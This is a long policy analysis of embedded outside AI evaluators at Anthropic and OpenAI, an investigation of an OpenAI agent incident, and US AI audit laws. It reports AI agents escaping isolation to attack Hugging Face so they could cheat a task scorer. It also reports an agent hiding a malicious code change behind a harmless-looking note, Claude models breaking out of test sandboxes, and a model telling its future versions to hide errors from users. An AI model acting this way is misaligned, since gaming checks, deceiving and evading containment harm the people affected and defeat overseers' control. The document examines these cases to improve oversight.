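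In that announcement, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. Four weeks later, METR was the only evaluator with that access. CNA reports that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture was called an embedded evaluator but did not yet have the access that the term implied.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described this as money for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. Neither described it as a budget for examining Claude, so the sum doesn't indicate how closely Accenture will examine the model.

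Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Paying the evaluator is in tension with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially. But Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive losing one evaluation contract.

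The wider business relationship is a more serious problem. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, that could hurt Accenture's other sales. More than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on the day of the announcement asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine, and Accenture seems to fail that test.

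METR pays for its own work, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own a stake in the company they evaluate. That rule may become harder to enforce if Anthropic sells shares to the public, which it planned to do in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

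### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators place examiners inside the biggest banks to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and the largest difference is legal power.

In the United States, the examiners of a national bank work for a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They can legally examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find an unsafe practice, the agency can order the bank to stop it and fine the bank if it disobeys. Banks pay fees that fund the agency, but a bank can't pick its examiners or dismiss them for writing a harsh report.

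METR has none of these powers. It is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in, and it sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it. Anthropic's employees have permission to talk to the team, but the published accounts mention no duty to answer its questions. If the team finds a dangerous practice, it can tell Anthropic and the public but can't order anyone to stop.

METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, while their reports are generally confidential. But publication is also METR's only real source of pressure. A bank regulator can still act on a finding it has to keep secret, whereas METR can do little about a finding Anthropic redacts except use its right to complain about the redaction.

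Size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He notes that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

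For METR's November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a team of six could handle about two such questions at a time, so Krell is probably right that much will go unexamined. But every auditor has to sample, and a small team can still be useful if it chooses its own subjects and tells readers which areas it didn't examine.

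### How long the access lasts, and whether it can stop a release

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described Amodei's pledge as permanent, but Amodei used the weaker word "ongoing". Infobae, Clubic and CNA report neither a fixed term for METR's access nor any limit on Anthropic's freedom to end it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that Anthropic had made the commitment "voluntarily and unilaterally". Unless METR's contract guarantees otherwise, the company can presumably withdraw the access when it likes. Clubic describes the agreements as binding on METR's team, but it is unclear whether METR could enforce Anthropic's promises. Expelling the evaluators would embarrass a company that has urged its rivals to admit them, and this may be the strongest protection METR has. That protection would be weakest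 after a damaging finding, when Anthropic might find it less embarrassing to end the arrangement than to let it continue.

Amodei wants this arrangement to depend on law rather than goodwill. His November essay proposes legislation covering embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. He also hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

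In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that third-party evaluators should confirm this. That suggests a check before release, but no press account of the terms says that Anthropic must delay or change a release if METR finds a problem or can't give that confirmation.

METR could still influence a launch by publishing a warning beforehand, which it had no right to do in the GPT-4 pilot. This would work only if Anthropic dealt with redactions quickly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication, but the accounts of the final terms mention no deadline.

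METR also tests some Anthropic models before release under separate, unpaid agreements. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, METR addressed whether the model could speed up AI research and stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

### What METR has published since

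As of 23 November, METR's list of updates contained no report from the embedded team. The list also omitted METR's main assessment of 5 November, so a report from the team may still exist.

METR's staff had started on that assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it is not the team's first result. It is still the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from deep access to Anthropic.

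Working inside Anthropic let METR include unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Including the newer internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's current rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. These figures come from a single index that combines many test results. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or whether other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

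METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. It considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

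METR's inquiry into incidents involving Claude will be a harder test, because the subject is more embarrassing. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated. In early October, Tom's Guide reported that METR was investigating. METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading the models' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training conditions encouraged the behaviour. Most of this requires the kind of access that the embedded team now has, though neither METR nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the team's six members are doing the work.

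Anthropic says the behaviour is unlikely to show up in ordinary use. METR could check that claim against the training records in its inquiry, but its list of 23 November includes no report on the Claude incidents.

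## Outside assessors at OpenAI: the Hugging Face investigation and the November 2026 agreements

Eleven weeks before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to investigate a single incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on hacking tasks. It had meant to isolate them, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, so that they could cheat.

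*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and took part under a contract with METR. OpenAI paid none of them for the investigation.

### How two days became six

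The investigators and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, and the first visit began that evening. The investigators planned two days on site to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July.

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw chain of thought of one agent. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This makes the sample useful for reconstructing the break-in but unrepresentative of the agents as a group.

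In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. The investigators still noted gaps in their second report, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August. It was not until this third visit that OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

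The fuller data let the investigators correct at least one basic mistake. Many of the agents' messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was a name, usually for an agent that had organised much of the work, so a report published after the second visit would have included the mistake.

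The investigators could also check how complete the new set was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked through the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Such a check gives much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for extra days, even though each visit gave them more material about a serious failure of its own. But the investigators couldn't have insisted on those days. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, they could only have published what they had and listed the gaps.

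### AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and inspected a small number of passages themselves. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing, and by the third visit it was letting them process text ten times as fast as before.

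The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, some of which were wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

They also worried about a bias that is harder to spot, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a note that made the change look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The published report may therefore be too charitable to the attacking agents in places.

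GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. A second model from a different developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its transcripts sent to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided that problem.

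Greenblatt was blunter on social media, where he wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones quotes him and concludes that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That's fair, but without AI the investigators could not have done anything similar in the time they had.

Some of their findings also depend on it less than others. The investigators counted the messages on the board largely by sorting files that used a recognisable naming convention. The agents' motives are less certain. An AI classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and the investigators had no time to check these results carefully.

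### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases.

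OpenAI also removed some details of how often the agents' computing environments had reset themselves, which the authors did not think mattered. It made a more important cut to the information about how it had trained and used the internal model that ran most of the attacking agents, which would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

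The edits are harder to assess than the redactions, which are marked with a note. The authors changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and a reader can't tell whether a paragraph originally sounded more alarming.

The authors also wrote that a report like theirs might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction discussions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

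Their concern was reasonable, because evaluators learn nothing if no company invites them. But the concern gives them the strongest reason to soften their reports on the most serious incidents. They were honest to admit this in print, but readers still can't tell which sentences it affected.

A right of entry that didn't depend on the developer's goodwill would remove much of this pressure. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after sufficiently severe incidents.

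### What METR had proposed on 28 July

The day before the investigation began, METR had published its own proposal for how outsiders should examine such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted a full investigation to establish what the agents did and then trace the cause back to their training. Investigators would need to be able to:

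- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview the developer's staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred during training.

METR added that it would help to retrain models without certain parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed. It accepted that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public some basic facts sooner.

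The August investigation was of the narrower kind. The investigators eventually received most of the relevant transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved under different conditions.

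Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It probably had, because many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The question was worth asking, though the answer shifts some attention from the model to the test.

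The investigators did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May, and one pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from other agents. An auditor free to choose its own questions would surely have pursued both leads.

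California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's own report on the attack drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so their findings shouldn't be read as an endorsement of it. Their investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack.

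### Altman's pledge and the three dismissals

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators and give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Within days, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Reuters' sources said the company was still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work.

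Around the beginning of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has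 not said publicly what they did.

All three dispute this explanation:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.
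- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had not been able to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have good evidence it can't publish, since there are legal and ethical reasons to keep personnel matters private. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. But both sides agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the dispute, and other OpenAI employees now know that.

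This affects access because an evaluator learns only what people are willing to say. An employee who isn't sure which disclosures OpenAI permits, and who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably say as little as possible. The evaluator may have formal permission to interview that employee and still never hear about the problem. This is true even if OpenAI was justified, because the remaining staff can't see the evidence either.

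In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

A clear written rule would help, but staff would also need to know that OpenAI could not punish them for answering an evaluator honestly. Reuters reports that protection from retaliation is one of the demands in the evaluators' September open letter.

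### The four agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Each will study a different part of OpenAI's safety work. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment |
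| **Duration** | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks | Not reported |
| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Relevant checkpoints, records of training and testing, and monitoring records for that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents and approved researchers | Models' internal workings and OpenAI's internal systems |
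| **Main audience** | The public | The public | The public, except for results on internal-only models | OpenAI's own researchers |
| **Payment** | Not reported | None, under METR's usual policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Publication** | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information | Findings, subject to redaction of confidential information | Findings, subject to redaction, but nothing on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |

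Apollo's work is the closest of the four to an audit because it tests specific claims against non-public evidence. Its six-person team will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, and whether demanding tests can provoke them to do so. The team will also look for such attempts during internal use and judge whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind them. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users. It adds that the start date of Apollo's project was not yet known.

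Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI can also redact evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can conclude.

METR's assessment covers one training run, but METR can decide what to look for within it. It can also sample the model at different points in training, so it may learn when an unwanted behaviour appeared. The investigators in August could not do this. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems. This would follow an exercise in which METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that watch for misaligned behaviour inside OpenAI. METR announced on 22 October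 that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to judge alignment. This is a useful subject even for a short project, because good scores mean very little if the tests miss important kinds of misbehaviour. But thezvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about a model like the one that ran most of the agents in the July attack.

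Goodfire's agreement looks more like a research collaboration. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems, which could make the models safer, but the public will see only part of what it learns. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That may count in favour of Goodfire's independence, but it might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

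OpenAI chose all four organisations, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases it must approve each member of their teams. Under the reported terms, none of the four organisations can delay a release.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

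Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a faulty setting left one group of internal agents unmonitored for two weeks. This would weaken any claim that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because attempts by those agents could have gone unnoticed. The assessor asks for the system's logs, and OpenAI says sharing them would be a security risk. The assessor then asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, and OpenAI declines.

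Apollo may now report that OpenAI declined to attest to a relevant statement and that this made Apollo less confident in its conclusion about internal use. It may not report that a group of agents went unmonitored. Readers can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken, the fact was a trade secret, or OpenAI simply found it embarrassing.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong, especially about systems another team runs, and an assessor shouldn't publish every rumour it hears. Apollo doesn't need an attestation for a fact it can confirm from records, so the rule does little harm unless OpenAI withholds those records, in which case it does a great deal.

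Apollo's terms also change the purpose of employee interviews. In its 2025 pilot with Anthropic, METR sought interviews partly to test the company's attestations. Under Apollo's terms, an attestation from OpenAI can determine whether an employee's statement becomes public. A company is least likely to confirm statements that contradict its account, and those are the most valuable to an auditor.

According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI also approves in advance certain employees with whom Apollo can speak freely. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

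For routine technical questions, this may work well enough. But if an engineer thought a manager had ignored a warning, OpenAI would learn about the engineer's approach before the real conversation began. After the October dismissals, few people in that position are likely to come forward.

### The pledge, the October proposal and the agreed terms

The November terms give the assessors much less access than OpenAI's employees have. An OpenAI researcher who wanted to know why a team had skipped a safety check could ask its members or search Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors has access to Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

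Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI was quietly retreating from it. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted by thezvi, that during his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much more. As former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, both have reasons to judge it harshly. Mother Jones, another critic, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But much of the criticism is based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves.

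OpenAI explains the limits by saying that its procedures, which the assessors helped develop, balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Thezvi finds that link plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

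Some of these reasons are convincing. If six people have free access to source code and internal messages, one careless person could do serious damage, and a short project is a sensible way to test the arrangements. Confidentiality also explains why OpenAI wants to redact reports. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and has given METR's team broader access.

OpenAI's reasons also don't explain the most important omission: no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Thezvi calls such checks the primary function of an embedded evaluator, and they were one of the main tasks in the proposal by Amodei that Altman promised to match. An evaluator could do much of this work by reading internal policies, checking dates and interviewing the people who made the decisions. That would reveal far fewer technical secrets than the training records OpenAI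 is already willing to show METR.

METR had also asked for more in October, when it published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's models, including the worst things the developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that METR thought outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the code for training models and the company's tools for simulating situations.

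OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than this proposal, which it described as a broad survey of misalignment. METR will instead study one large training run. The narrower scope may suit a first project, since it lets METR go deeper. Studying one run could also reveal a fault in methods that OpenAI uses elsewhere.

But a reassuring result would apply only to that run. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, and an assessment of the company's largest run could miss a smaller project with worse problems.

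OpenAI has outlined two further projects that could be broader in scope. METR's second assessment still depends on agreement about what it will cover. Transluce and OpenAI plan to start another project in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions.

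## Audit laws in the United States, from hiring software to frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could have refused them, but a law can make audits compulsory. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get audits of certain AI tools they use to screen job applicants. These tools are unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the city's experience shows what can happen when audits are required.

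### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool moves forward 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. As AI Audits USA explains, auditors calculate the ratio for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. The combinations matter because a tool might treat women fairly overall, and Black applicants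 fairly overall, but still reject most Black women.

The four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The example tool's ratio is well below that, but Local Law 144 sets no failing score. The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website and can then keep using the tool. A woman the tool rejected could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio might help her case.

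The law therefore relies heavily on publication, but employers have published very little. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to job applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13.

The employers that posted nothing may not have been breaking the law, because an employer without a covered tool has nothing to post. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers largely judge this for themselves. One that gives the software's ranking and the recruiter's opinion equal weight can decide that it needs no audit, and an outsider who finds nothing on its website can't tell whether it decided honestly.

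In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the city's AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA.

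Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, rarely looked for violations on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These fines could add up quickly, but few employers had reason to expect the department to catch them.

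Local Law 144 defines its measure so exactly that two auditors with the same data should get the same number, an advantage no frontier audit has yet. The law has still had little visible effect, because employers decide whether it applies to them, a bad score has no consequence under the law, and the city rarely checked compliance.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither had required them to hire an auditor. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

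The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of every "large frontier developer". This term covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds are much less open to dispute than New York City's definition of a hiring tool. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

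**What the auditor checks.** Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities, protects its models' weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

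The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework, publishing a report with each new model, and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

From 2028 someone will have to check this kind of compliance, which none of OpenAI's four assessors will do. For example, if a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before employees can use a new model, an auditor can list the year's models, find the test records and compare the dates. This doesn't require a theory of AI risk, and it could reveal that a company skips its own checks when it is in a hurry.

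The audit can't establish whether the developer's promises were good enough. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so a company with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and pass. The state can also fine a company for breaking its framework, which gives the company a reason to keep the wording loose. An auditor can catch a company breaking a specific promise, such as "We test every model for hacking ability before internal use." A vague one, such as "We assess relevant risks at appropriate stages," carries much less risk of a fine and gives everyone else almost nothing to check. A developer can revise its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

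The Illinois Act's duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so the first auditors will have only a short record to examine if they begin early in 2028.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. METR also saw unredacted reports at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are reasonable ways to protect trade secrets, but auditors who can't take proper notes will struggle to compare hundreds of records.

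The audit provisions don't mention testing models or interviewing staff. An auditor who wanted to do either would have to argue that it fell under the general right to necessary materials. Documents may be enough for checking dates and signatures, but an auditor who wants to know whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving agents would need to test it, as METR's staff member did at Anthropic.

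Employees may also hesitate to talk to an auditor. The Act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list the auditor among these recipients, which might worry a cautious employee after the dismissals at OpenAI. The employee could still go to the state's attorney general, but that is a much bigger step than answering an auditor's question.

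The auditor delivers the full report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets, anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law requires it to withhold. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

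DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see only what the company publishes on its website. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The legislature could easily have let the attorney general read every full report in confidence.

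The Act also gives the auditor no right to comment publicly on the redactions, a right that METR's embedded team has at Anthropic. An Illinois auditor might have to stay silent, because the developer can impose confidentiality requirements.

An adverse audit finding may describe a violation of the Act, such as a developer breaking a promise in its framework, but the finding is not itself a violation. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act doesn't let the auditor or the state delay or withdraw a model, and because audits are annual, a developer could release several models between reports.

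The comptroller's findings in New York City suggest another risk, that officials may not read the audits closely. Illinois requires its officials to review the reports of serious safety incidents that developers send them, but the Act does not require them to review the audit reports. Large developers must cover the cost of administering the Act, so the state should at least have money to review them.

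**Who hires the auditor.** The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule would clearly bar an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it might not bar Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, from auditing Anthropic.

### California regulates auditors, and New York requires no audit

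California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. The state's earlier frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require audits.

The signed text of SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Developers may hire one but are not required to. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately calls this a "voluntary flexible framework", although it also describes the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations".

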